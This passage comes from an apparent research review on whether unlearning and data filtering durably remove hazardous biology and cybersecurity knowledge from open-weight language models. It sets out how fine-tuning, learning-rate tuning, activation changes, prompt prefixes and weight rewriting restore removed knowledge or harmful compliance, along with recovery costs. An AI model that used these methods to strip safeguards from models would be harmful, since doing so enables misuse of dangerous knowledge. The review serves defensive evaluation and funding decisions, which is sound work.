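Because attackers can use whichever model is cheapest, a method's value depends on how likely every developer is to adopt it, as well as on how much it raises recovery cost. Suppose one method raises recovery cost to $10,000 and is cheap enough that each of the four developers has a 90% chance of adopting it. Another raises recovery cost to $100,000 but damages the model's general biology knowledge, so each developer has only a 50% chance of adopting it. If the developers decide independently, there is about a 66% chance that all four adopt the first method and a 6% chance that all four adopt the second. The first is the better investment unless the extra $90,000 would stop some especially dangerous attackers. With either method, once somebody posts a recovered model, it becomes the cheapest alternative for other attackers.

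## The case against funding knowledge removal

Some critics argue that funders should not pay for knowledge removal at all, whichever standard they would use to judge it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Methods applied after training hide knowledge instead of removing it.
2. Each time developers have claimed that a model resists fine-tuning, other researchers have undone the defence with a modest amount of further training.
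3. The next method will probably fail in the same way, so the money would do more good if funders spent it on other safeguards.

Some critics doubt only unlearning, while others doubt all removal methods, including data filtering, because an attacker can teach the subject to a model that never saw it. A well-filtered model has little hidden knowledge, so evidence of hidden knowledge counts only against unlearning, and critics of filtering need separate reasons.

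The researchers who supplied most of the evidence don't draw the final conclusion themselves. They mostly want better methods and harder tests.

### Relearning results from 2024

When Li and colleagues introduced their method, they concluded that it does not prevent relearning in open models. They had designed it for companies that keep their weights private, but they also tested what an attacker with the weights could do. They applied it to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr-7B is based, and then fine-tuned the resulting model on computing text until its error stopped falling. The model's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP recovered.

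The experiment covered only one model and one subject, and there was little to recover, since unlearning had lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score only from 42.9% to 24.9%. The paper is also inconsistent about which text was used in the attack. The description of the experiment names the retain set, which covers harmless topics such as databases and operating systems, while the caption to the results names the forget set, which covers hacking. If the attack used the retain set, the knowledge must have survived unlearning, but if it used the forget set, the fine-tuning may have retaught some of it.

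As evidence that their method, RMU, did more than hide the knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from the treated model's activations, and it did only slightly better than guessing. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that this evidence was misleading. They also got close to chance when they tried to read answers from an RMU model's activations, but they then recovered nearly all of the lost score by other means.

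They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the public RMU model. They trained the second with negative preference optimization (NPO), which teaches a model to treat hazardous answers as ones to avoid. The third had ordinary refusal training on the same topics, to test whether unlearning added anything. The table gives scores on 1,273 WMDP biology questions, on which the untreated model scored 64.4%.

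| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from outside the hazardous set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Altering activations, with the weights unchanged | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding a prompt prefix found by automated search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Ten general examples cannot teach a model enough virology to gain 30 points, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. RMU was meant to improve on refusal training but did worse under every attack in the table, so a developer who chose it for an open model would have gained nothing. NPO resisted the attacks best, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

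These scores exaggerate how much useful help an attacker would get. RMU makes a model produce gibberish on hazardous subjects. Some prefixes restored the model's ability to hold a conversation, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that scored best on the multiple-choice test did not always restore this ability. The experiments are strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with it.

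Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested written answers instead. They chose 15 WMDP questions and used a language model to turn public articles on related topics into paragraphs of general background. They checked that none of the paragraphs directly answered a test question. After fine-tuning the treated models on this text, they asked 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10.

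With gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted text, the average rating was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after the attack. In a version of the experiment that needed less compute, unlearning changed only small add-on matrices, and the attack raised ratings from between 1 and 1.67 to just over 5 for three different methods. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 5.92. The ratings measure how relevant and helpful an answer looked to GPT-4, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

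Hu and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment to find out why related text is enough. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". After 17 steps, the pair came back in every test if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them. Much of virology probably behaves like the frequent pair, because the same facts appear together in many papers.

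The attack became less effective as Hu and colleagues carried out more unlearning before it. Against RMU, it restored multiple-choice scores but not the ability to complete sentences. It also worked better with more relevant text. In the experiment with names, gibberish brought back the pair in 9% of tests, and a list of female names did so in 20%. The contrast with Łucki's ten examples is smaller than it looks, because those came from a collection of general biology papers.

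These results agree with Deeb and Roger's finding that retraining a model on some facts restores others. For the methods in use in 2024, the results together establish the first step of the pessimists' argument.

### The record by 2026

Casper and colleagues surveyed the failures that followed and report that attackers have consistently undone the leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. Developers of new defences often claim that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but in other researchers' tests even the best defences, including those built specifically for tamper resistance, last only several hundred steps. The few methods that survive several rounds of fine-tuning usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

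The gap between defenders' claims and the outside tests is hard to measure because defenders count examples and the outside testers count steps. A step usually processes several examples. If each step uses eight, 300 steps amount to 2,400 examples, which is within the range that defenders claim. The difference in units may therefore explain some of the disagreement, although the outside testers also tried more kinds of attack.

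The survey was published in 2026, but the work it cites dates from 2025 or earlier. Casper and colleagues say that nobody had yet compared all the main types of defence thoroughly. They also suggest that developers could run tamper-resistance training for much longer or during pretraining, and train against a wider range of attacks.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU, one of the older methods, to Llama 3.1 8B and then ran Deeb and Roger's test. The untreated model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and the attack in the test raised it to 54.6%. RMU also reduced the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 52.8%, so the developer would have lost a good deal of general ability for almost no lasting protection.

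### Methods that claim resistance

Xiao and colleagues think they know why unlearning fails, and their proposed remedy follows from the explanation. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. Most of the variation lies along a few dominant directions, which many texts share, and the rest is spread thinly over many minor ones. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly changes the dominant directions and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. According to their mathematical analysis, the share of the change along a direction that an attacker reverses is about

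$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. Their method, minor-component unlearning, removes the dominant directions from the calculation of the training error, so unlearning has to work mainly on the minor ones.

For example, suppose $c\sigma^2$ is 0.05 for a dominant direction and a hundredth of that for a minor one.

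| Relearning steps | Reversed along the dominant direction | Reversed along the minor direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 39% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

By this formula, the method makes the attacker use a hundred times as much computing but does not stop the attack. O'Brien and colleagues have already run an attack of 10,000 steps for about $50. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker could not reliably reverse the minor directions even with unlimited training, because the updates along them tend to cancel out. The formula and Xiao and colleagues' argument both rest on a simplified, linear model of training, so they need support from a long experiment.

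The results of the experiments they did run are more mixed than the method's name suggests. The table shows results for WMDP biology, on which the untreated Llama model scored 64.0%. All the versions start from MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their old values. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an addition that Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang proposed in 2025, filters the dominant directions out of each weight update.

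| Method | Before the attack | After the attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking and minor-component unlearning | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and minor-component unlearning | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

Minor-component unlearning lowered the score after the attack by only 1.3 points on its own and by 3.3 points when added to CIR. CIR accounted for most of the improvement, with almost no loss on MMLU, where the untreated model scored 65.1%. On cybersecurity, CIR cut the score after the attack from 55.8% to 37.2%, and the new method cut it further to 31.6%.

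All the tests of minor-component unlearning, including one attack adapted to the defence, come from the team that built it. The evidence for CIR is somewhat better because Xiao and colleagues did not invent it. They had an interest in showing that it left room for improvement, but still found that it blocked most of the recovery in biology. The minor-component result is the most encouraging one for unlearning so far, but other versions of the method were less reliable. Removing 2 directions instead of 8 gave a score of 36.7% after the attack, worse than CIR alone.

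Passing Deeb and Roger's test also suggests only that relearning part of the subject no longer brings back the rest. Xiao and colleagues did not measure the cost of teaching the whole subject again from a large collection of papers, and they did not test jailbreaks.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that ordinary unlearning installs a single mechanism that suppresses all the hazardous material, so relearning any part of it switches the mechanism off for all of it. Layered unlearning is meant to create several mechanisms. The developer divides the material into groups, say A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while continuing to train on B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. An attacker who relearns C should disable only the mechanism from the last stage and leave A suppressed.

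Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B by fine-tuning on some groups and measuring accuracy on the others. They first attacked with multiple-choice questions and then with the underlying text.

| Attacker trains on | Tested on | Form of attack | Ordinary RMU | Layered RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | Questions | 43% | 26% |
| C | A | Text | 50% | 36% |
| A | C | Questions | 45% | 50% |
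| A | C | Text | 49% | 54% |

Layering protected the group that the model unlearned first, but it made the last group easier to recover for an attacker who had text on A. Only the developer knows the order, but an attacker with material on all three topics can try each of them. That attacker may not need the knowledge to spread between groups.

The text attack was stronger against both versions of RMU, and Qian and colleagues deserve credit for finding this while testing their own defence. They accepted treated models that had lost up to 10% of their accuracy on material the models were supposed to retain. Their method needs careful tuning at each stage and more computing than ordinary unlearning, and the difficulty grows with the number of groups. They did not test attacks that use unrelated data, and every result comes from the team that developed the method.

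### Doubts about any removal

Data filtering has a better record than unlearning. O'Brien's filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas outside testers have needed only a few hundred to defeat the best post-training defences. The repeated failure of those defences is therefore a poor argument against filtering. Better arguments are that teaching a filtered model the missing knowledge can take very little compute and that filtering may not remove the danger.

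Casper and colleagues provide some of the evidence for the second objection. They judge that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering produces fairly durable safeguards, but that filtering for toxic language, willingness to answer harmful requests or narrow scientific topics does not. Nobody knows whether a model could assemble a dangerous skill from harmless text that passed a filter, or whether larger models would need more extensive filtering.

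Removal can also hurt the people who defend against attacks. When Li and colleagues applied their method to Yi-34B, a larger chat model, its score on an exam in ordinary computer security fell from 84% to 46%. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general knowledge.

In tests on other subjects, the loss depended on what the model had to keep. When Li and colleagues removed physics from Zephyr, its score on related mathematics hardly changed (34.6% to 33.5%), but when they removed law, its score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. A hazardous subject that shares most of its content with a useful one is a poor candidate for removal by this method. Li and colleagues think that biology is a better candidate than cybersecurity, because some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes,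 has little defensive use.

These are good reasons to choose subjects carefully, but they don't rule out filtering a well-defined part of biology from an expensive model's training data, especially if text on that subject is hard for an attacker to find.

### Other uses for the money

The third step of the pessimists' argument depends on what else a grant could fund. For open-weight models, the alternatives that Casper and colleagues review also have serious weaknesses. Encrypting a model so that it runs only on inputs approved by the developer works for models with up to tens of millions of weights, but the models in O'Brien's experiment had 6.9 billion. Locking a model to particular chips requires specialised hardware. A developer can keep some layers on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct them if the missing portion is small. Watermarks and methods for tracing a model's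 ancestry help investigators track where a model has spread, but they don't prevent misuse.

A stronger alternative use of the money is testing what an attacker could do with a model. When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release. Such tests don't make a model safer by themselves, but the results can give a developer reason not to publish it, which is the one decision an attacker cannot undo.

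The best alternatives for biology may lie outside the model. Li and colleagues recommend screening all orders for synthetic DNA, and RAND's study of biological attacks likewise includes measures beyond AI models. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example, who could choose among four developers' models, also needs materials:

$$C_{\text{attack}} = \min(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) + C_{\text{materials}}$$

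Removing knowledge from a single model leaves the attacker's total cost unchanged, but raising the cost of materials by $5,000 adds $5,000 whichever model the attacker uses. Screening DNA orders therefore doesn't require every AI developer to cooperate, though it does require DNA suppliers to. It can't fully replace knowledge removal, because some hazardous knowledge concerns ways around such controls, and an attack on a computer network may need no materials.

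### How far the failures justify stopping

Repeated failure is evidence that the next method will fail too, but the strength of that evidence depends on how similar the methods are. As a rough estimate, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success after $n$ failures and no successes. That is about 8% after ten failures and about 3% after thirty.

Suppose a grant costs $1 million and a method that lasted would be worth $20 million to the funder. An 8% chance of success is worth about $1.6 million, so the grant makes sense, while a 3% chance is worth about $600,000, so it doesn't. The rule treats every method as a draw from the same pool. That is reasonable for small variations on RMU, but less reasonable for CIR, which has already held up better when a rival team tested it. It would also be a mistake to count the failures of unlearning against data filtering.

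The value of success is the weaker part of the case for unlearning. If a model never trained on the subject can be taught it with few resources, even an 80% chance of successful unlearning would be worth little. Success is worth more when teaching the subject takes substantial resources, or when the unlearning method also slows later learning.

The record therefore supports ending grants for new ways of editing finished models for open release when the only evidence for them is that they resisted short attacks in their developers' own tests. It doesn't support ending work on filtering. It also applies less to models behind a company's own interface, where the attacker cannot change the weights. Unlearning may still help there as one layer among several, although people have broken RMU with handwritten jailbreaks. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models are more exposed because,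 as Hu and colleagues point out, their attack could work through such a service. Li and colleagues propose applying unlearning again after a customer's fine-tuning and before the model goes into use.

CIR is the main exception among methods for editing finished models, because its result in biology is good enough to follow up but too recent to trust. A sensible grant would pay an outside team to attack it for 10,000 or more training steps with a large collection of text. Most of the money would go on the testers' time, since the computing costs little.

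## Whether published recovery costs are those of a capable attacker

All four standards depend on the cost of the cheapest attack that works, but a test measures only the cost of attacks that somebody tried. If a cheaper attack exists, the published recovery cost is too high, and a funder who relies on it will overestimate the method's strength.

### The cheapest attack

The recovery time of an attack is the number of training updates it needs to bring a model to a stated level. To state an attack, the tester has to fix the training text, the weights the attack may change and the training settings. For attack $A$ and level $L$,

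$$T_A(L) = \min\{\,t : \text{score after } t \text{ updates of } A \text{ is at least } L\,\}$$

If the model never reaches the level, the time is infinite. A capable attacker can choose from a whole family of attacks, $\mathcal{F}$, and would pick the fastest:

$$T^*(L) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{F}} T_A(L)$$

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* uses nearly the same definitions, with training error in place of the score. These definitions count only training updates, so an estimate of the attacker's total cost must add the cost of any changes the attacker makes to the weights before training.

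Suppose testers try three attacks. One reaches the level after 900 updates, another after 400, and the last never does. The most efficient attack then needs at most 400 updates, but one that nobody tried might need only 50. The tests give an upper bound on the lowest recovery cost but no lower bound, even when an attack fails. A published recovery cost can therefore show that a method fails the attacker's-budget standard, but not, by itself, that it passes.

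The recovery ratio should divide the lowest recovery cost for the treated model by the lowest for the never-trained baseline, so overestimating either one skews it. If testers search hard for a fast attack on the treated model but use default settings on the baseline, the ratio comes out too low. It comes out too high if they put too little effort into attacking the treated model.

### Small changes to the test

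*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines how fragile such tests are for two defences. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, and TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), the original conclusions about both defences did not hold when Qi's team repeated the attack with other random seeds, or changed the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the fine-tuning data.

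An attacker can make most of these changes without understanding the defence. A new random seed usually just changes details such as the order of the training examples. If a defence holds on three seeds out of four, an attacker needs four runs on average, which costs $200 at $50 a run.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, show how much the learning rate can matter. This setting controls how far each update moves the weights. They attacked models based on Llama 3.1 8B, treated with various defences, for up to 510 steps at five learning rates, with three seeds each. They counted the steps until the model's score on WMDP biology passed 60%.

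| Model | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the second lowest | Steps at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| RMU | Not within 510 | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not within 510 | 40 | 33 |
| NPO | Not within 510 | 66 | 46 |
| TAR | Not within 510 | 126 | 66 |

A tester who used only the lowest learning rate could have reported that all four defences survived a 510-step attack. At the next-lowest rate, none lasted more than about 126 steps. TAR did best, but at the highest rate the attacker needed only 56 more steps against it than against no defence.

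The same experiment included O'Brien's strictly filtered model. At one learning rate it still scored 47.6% after 510 steps, and at the next higher rate it passed 60% after about 126. This is consistent with O'Brien's finding that the filtered models still trailed after 10,000 steps, because O'Brien compared them with an unfiltered model after the same attack, while Rosati and colleagues used a fixed score. The 60% threshold is also above the 52.8% that the unfiltered model scored before any attack, so some of the gain may come from practice with this kind of test. But given the gap between 126 and 10,000 steps, neither number should be quoted as the model's recovery cost.

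### Longer attacks

An attacker who holds the weights can also keep training. Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens then, but they measured harmful compliance, meaning whether a model answers requests it should refuse. They also used models from which no knowledge had been removed.

The paper first appeared in May 2026 as *One Step to the Side*, with a subtitle about adaptive adversaries, who know the defence and tune the attack against it. The later version makes the narrower claim that defences erode under continued training. Its attacker uses the same data and objective against every model instead of adapting to each defence.

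Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and concluded that each relies on limited assumptions about the attacker, such as a short simulated attack or a bounded change to the weights. Nothing enforces the protection once training has moved the model outside those assumptions. A developer could simulate longer attacks, but has to stop before release, and the attacker chooses a budget afterwards.

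They then ran 96 attacks of 3,375 steps each. Of these, 72 covered six defences on four models at three learning rates, and the other 24 were on undefended models. They measured harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and general ability at 21 points in each run. These measurements give a cost curve, which plots what the attacker has gained against the training done so far.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise in harmfulness was 0.372, but individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences had made almost no difference by the end, with the six defended models finishing between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528.

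One defence, VAA, held on one model. It trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, with extra attention to the examples on which safety is weakest. On Zephyr-7B, harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But at release the treated model already scored only 42.5% on a short test of general ability, against 66.4% for the original, and at the highest learning rate it fell to 37.8% by the end of the attack. An attacker who wants a capable assistant would have little use for it. In other runs the model became harmful but lost some general ability. With CTRAP, a defence meant to make a model collapse under harmful training, Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while its general ability fell from 57.4% to 50.1%.

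It is uncertain how much of this carries over to knowledge removal. Restoring compliance should be easier than teaching a model something new. None of the six defences came from the family designed to strip harmful information from a model's activations, which is the approach closest to unlearning. One began as a method for unlearning WMDP biology, but Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to make models refuse. Each run also used only one seed.

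The cost curve is worth copying. Zloczower and colleagues take the idea from work on adversarial inputs, where Carlini and others advised in 2019 that testers should double the length of an attack and check that its success doesn't increase. Few realistic attackers could make 100 attempts but not 1,000. But even a full curve gives only an upper limit on the attacker's cost. The learning rate in these runs followed a schedule designed for all 3,375 steps, so the score after 300 steps is not the best that a 300-step attack could achieve.

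In a competing result, also on harmful compliance, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that its defence, PATCHER, keeps about the same lead over other methods as the attack gets longer. The developers also tested attacks adapted to the defence, with changed training settings and objectives. The steady lead is encouraging, but it only shows how PATCHER compares with other defences. If one defence lets 20% of harmful requests through and another 50%, and a longer attack raises these to 60% and 90%, the lead is still 30 points even though both defences have failed.

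### The limit on slowing an attacker's training

Some developers try to make the model harder to train, and Rosati and colleagues studied the limits of this approach. Training changes the weights in steps, which must be smaller when the error curves more sharply as the weights change. If the steps are too large, training breaks down and the model loses its general ability.

The SpecDef defence rewrites a few layers so that the model gives the same answers, but its error curves far more sharply as the weights change. The safe step size for fine-tuning then becomes so small that rounding erases the updates. Preparing a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds. With the defence set to a strength of 10,000, every ordinary attack that tried to restore WMDP biology knowledge to Llama 3.1 8B broke the model. The defence also stops people from fine-tuning the model for harmless purposes.

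Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who knows about the defence can undo it by making the model larger. If the defender multiplies the relevant quantity by $M$, an attacker who makes the defended layers $k$ times as numerous can reduce the multiplier to

$$M^{1/k}$$

Doubling the number of layers reduces a multiplier $M$ of 1,000,000 to 1,000, and using six times as many layers reduces it to 10. The defender can raise $M$ enormously with almost no effort, but the compute the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

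They checked this on a language model with 360 million weights and the defence in every layer. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about 4 times larger, 1 million required about 6 times and 10 million about 10 times. At 10 million, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The same slowdown would raise the cost of O'Brien's $50 attack to about $140, and a tenfold increase would raise it to $500.

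The proof covers defences that work by controlling how fast training converges, and it relies on some standard assumptions about the network. It doesn't cover knowledge removal itself, but it does limit the main way of making a filtered model harder to teach than it naturally is. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defences can prevent accidents and deter attackers with little money or skill, but that stronger guarantees will need some other mechanism. A linear increase in cost could still matter if the attack is already expensive, since many attackers couldn't afford ten times $50,000.

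### Removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

Rosati is also the lead author of the October 2026 paper *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which proves that a model with no information about a subject need not be slow to learn it. The proof is short enough to follow by hand.

Take a task with two equally likely inputs, $x = -1$ and $x = +1$, where the right answer is always $y = x$. The model has one weight, $a$, and its answer is $ax$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it answers 0 to everything, and nobody can learn anything about the right answer from its output. An attacker now trains it to reduce the squared error:

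$$\tfrac{1}{2}(ax - y)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

The two sides are equal because $y = x$ and $x^2 = 1$ for both inputs. The slope of the error at $a = 0$ is $a - 1 = -1$. Training subtracts the slope times the step size, and with a step size of 1 the new weight is

$$a = 0 - 1 \times (-1) = 1$$

The model now gets every answer right after a single update. Before the update it held no information about the answers, but its input contained everything it needed except the right value for the weight $a$. The same holds for a model that never saw the unwanted material, because a developer could train a second weight on harmless data to do other useful work and leave $a$ at zero. So no rule of the form "a model with this little information needs at least $N$ updates" can be true in general for any $N$ above 1.

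A small change to the example shows that unlearning can end in very different places. Suppose the model answers $abx$, with two weights. Both $a = 0, b = 1$ and $a = 0, b = 0$ make it answer 0 to everything, and ordinary unlearning would count them as equally good. From the first, one update restores the right answers. From the second, this kind of training never moves the weights at all, because each weight's slope depends on the other weight, which is zero. (An attacker could get around that by nudging the weights first.)

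A model can also keep all of the information while recovery gets slower. In another of the paper's examples, a one-weight model is trained on a single harmful fact, coded as +1 or −1, and then on many harmless examples. Each harmless example shrinks the trace of the fact without erasing it. With a step size of 0.1 and 20 harmless examples, the weight ends at about +0.012 or −0.012. The model's answers barely show the fact, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell the fact from its sign. An attacker who retrains the model must move the weight slightly further than if the fact had come last.

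These results don't undermine Deeb and Roger's argument about jailbreaks, but they show that the absence of information is not a guarantee about retraining.

### Rewriting the weights

One model can have several recovery times, because different weights can produce the same behavior. A model that outputs $abx$ for input $x$ behaves identically with $a = b = 1$ and with $a = 4, b = \tfrac{1}{4}$. But when training changes both weights a little, the output changes at a rate proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 in the first version and about 16 in the second. The second version learns about eight times as fast at the start, as long as the steps don't overshoot. Large language models can be rewritten in similar ways, so an attacker can choose the version that learns fastest before starting to train.

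The researchers tried this on a very small language model that sorts news stories, after unlearning two of its four categories. With the same training examples, the treated model took 280 updates to recover as released, and 25 after a single rewrite of its weights that took little compute. A control model that had never had the news training took about 75. The recovery ratio for the released weights is 280 / 75, or about 3.7, so the method comfortably passes the never-trained standard. For the rewritten weights it is 25 / 75, or about 0.33, so the method fails. The comparison is rough, because the before-and-after figures come from one seed, the control was much worse at the categories it should have known, and nobody rewrote the control to make it faster.

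They then trained O'Brien's strictly filtered and unfiltered models on 1,172 WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, using three seeds, and tested them on 100 other questions. They also rewrote the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered model to learn more slowly, without changing the answers either model gave at release.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on the 100 other questions | Updates to pass 60% on the training questions |
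|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rewriting the filtered model closed the whole gap on the training questions. On the other questions it closed about three-fifths of the gap, reducing it from 14.7 points to 6.0. The rewriting needed no extra data and only one pass over part of the weights. The researchers conclude that safety measures in pretraining may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one accounts for how the weights are written.

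That conclusion goes further than the experiment. By the paper's own argument, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model, but the researchers tested the unfiltered model only in its released form and in a slowed-down form. If rewriting its weights can speed up the unfiltered model too, some of the gap would return. Slowing it down shows that the form of the weights alone can make a model seem resistant, but no attacker would slow down the model they were using.

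The attack was also short, at 293 updates. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for 10,000 steps, about 34 times as many. In a longer attack, the gap between the models could close entirely, or it could reopen once the models had made the easy gains and needed to learn biology, and 293 updates are too few to tell which would happen.

The measurements also have problems. The test has 100 questions, so each is worth a full point, and the filtered models' scores varied by 4 to 5 points between seeds. The researchers recorded accuracy every 25 updates, so the filtered model's improvement from 150 updates to 125 is a single interval. The released filtered model's 45.3% is about what always choosing the longest answer would score, though the rewritten model's 54.0% is harder to explain as guesswork. The researchers also used one learning rate throughout, and in a related experiment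 on a smaller model they show that one kind of rewriting is exactly equivalent to changing the learning rate. Tuning the learning rate separately for each of O'Brien's models might therefore have produced part of the same speed-up without any rewriting.

Even with these doubts, the experiment weakens the evidence that filtering slows relearning, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models depended heavily on a choice the attacker controls. It matters less for estimates of the computing cost, which was about $50 even without rewriting. The effect on the cost of data could be larger. The rewritten model scored nearly nine points higher on unseen questions after training on the same examples, so an attacker who uses rewriting might need less text.

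The paper dates from October 2026, so O'Brien's team and others have had little time to respond. To reply convincingly, they would need to rewrite both models so that they learn as fast as possible, tune the learning rate for each, and run the attack for at least 10,000 steps on scientific text.

### Tests with one fixed budget

Many evaluations of unlearning run the same short attack on every method. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran one on 11 treated versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each attack trained the model for five passes through 50 documents on the removed subject, or about 60 updates. They then measured how much accuracy returned on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

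| Effect of the unlearning method | Number of methods | Accuracy recovered by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Barely changed the model | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed the model without wrecking it | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Badly damaged general ability | 3 | 0 to 1.2 points |

The six methods with the smallest recovery are all useless, even though they look the most resistant. Three had removed almost nothing, so there was almost nothing to recover, and the other three had damaged the model so badly that a short attack couldn't repair it. With RMU, which did change the model in the intended way, the attack recovered 27.4 points. A low recovery figure therefore needs to be read alongside the score before the attack and a measure of general ability.

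Ataee and Triantafillou say that a stronger attack than theirs would recover more from every model, and they claim only an ordering of the methods at this budget.

The test can't go further because it measures a model's score after an attack with one budget, while a threshold requires knowing the budget at which the score reaches the dangerous level. If the measured score is below that level, the tester knows only that this attack needs a larger budget.

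For example, suppose the dangerous level is 55% and two treated models score 35% and 40% after 60 updates. The first looks stronger, but it might reach 55% after 70 updates while the second takes 50,000, or both might reach it after 90. A funder therefore can't tell from this test whether recovery costs $50 or $50,000.

Even the ranking of removal methods can change with the attack. In the experiments with five learning rates, a model treated with gradient difference outlasted one treated with TAR at the second-lowest rate (223 steps against 126) but not at the highest (50 against 66). Results varied so much between seeds that neither difference is reliable, and a ranking from one run should be treated with caution.

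A short test is still a good way to reject methods. If a model regains most of the removed knowledge in 60 updates, a longer attack can't improve the method's result, so a funder can stop there. Evaluations should start with the short test and save the search for a faster attack, which takes more work, for the methods that pass.

### Whether AI agents lower the price of skill

A novice can carry out fewer attacks than a specialist. In the notation above, the novice's family $\mathcal{F}$ is smaller, so the novice's cheapest attack costs at least as much as the specialist's, and usually more. An AI agent that can do machine-learning engineering would let the novice carry out more of the specialist's attacks.

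Some attacks that seem to require skill only require trying several settings. In the experiments by Rosati and colleagues, the choice among five learning rates determined whether an attack failed to restore a model in 510 steps or succeeded in 40. A simple script, or an agent that can start a training run and read its results, could try all five without understanding the defence.

Rewriting a model's weights or enlarging a defended model takes more understanding, and there the evidence from 2026 is limited. The researchers who rewrote O'Brien's models state that generative AI tools helped them design and run their experiments, which is evidence that such tools are useful to specialists in this kind of work. None of the 2026 attack studies described in this section tested whether a novice with the same tools could have found the attack. The researchers who rewrote the models also plan to release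 their code, which would lower the skill needed whether or not agents improve.

How much an agent saves depends on what else the attacker has to buy. If a specialist charges $4,000 to prepare and tune an attack, computing costs $400, and an agent can do the specialist's work for $100, then using the agent cuts the total from $4,400 to $500.

| The attacker's situation | With a specialist | With an agent | Saving |
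|---|---|---|---|
| Already has suitable text | $4,400 | $500 | 89% |
| Must spend $20,000 on text | $24,400 | $20,500 | 16% |
| Must find text, and the agent halves its cost | $24,400 | $10,500 | 57% |

An agent eliminates most of the recovery cost if the text is free, but cheaper engineering makes little difference if the text is expensive. In that case, it matters more whether an agent can find, select and clean the text as well as a specialist could.

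## Whether larger models and scarcer data raise the cost

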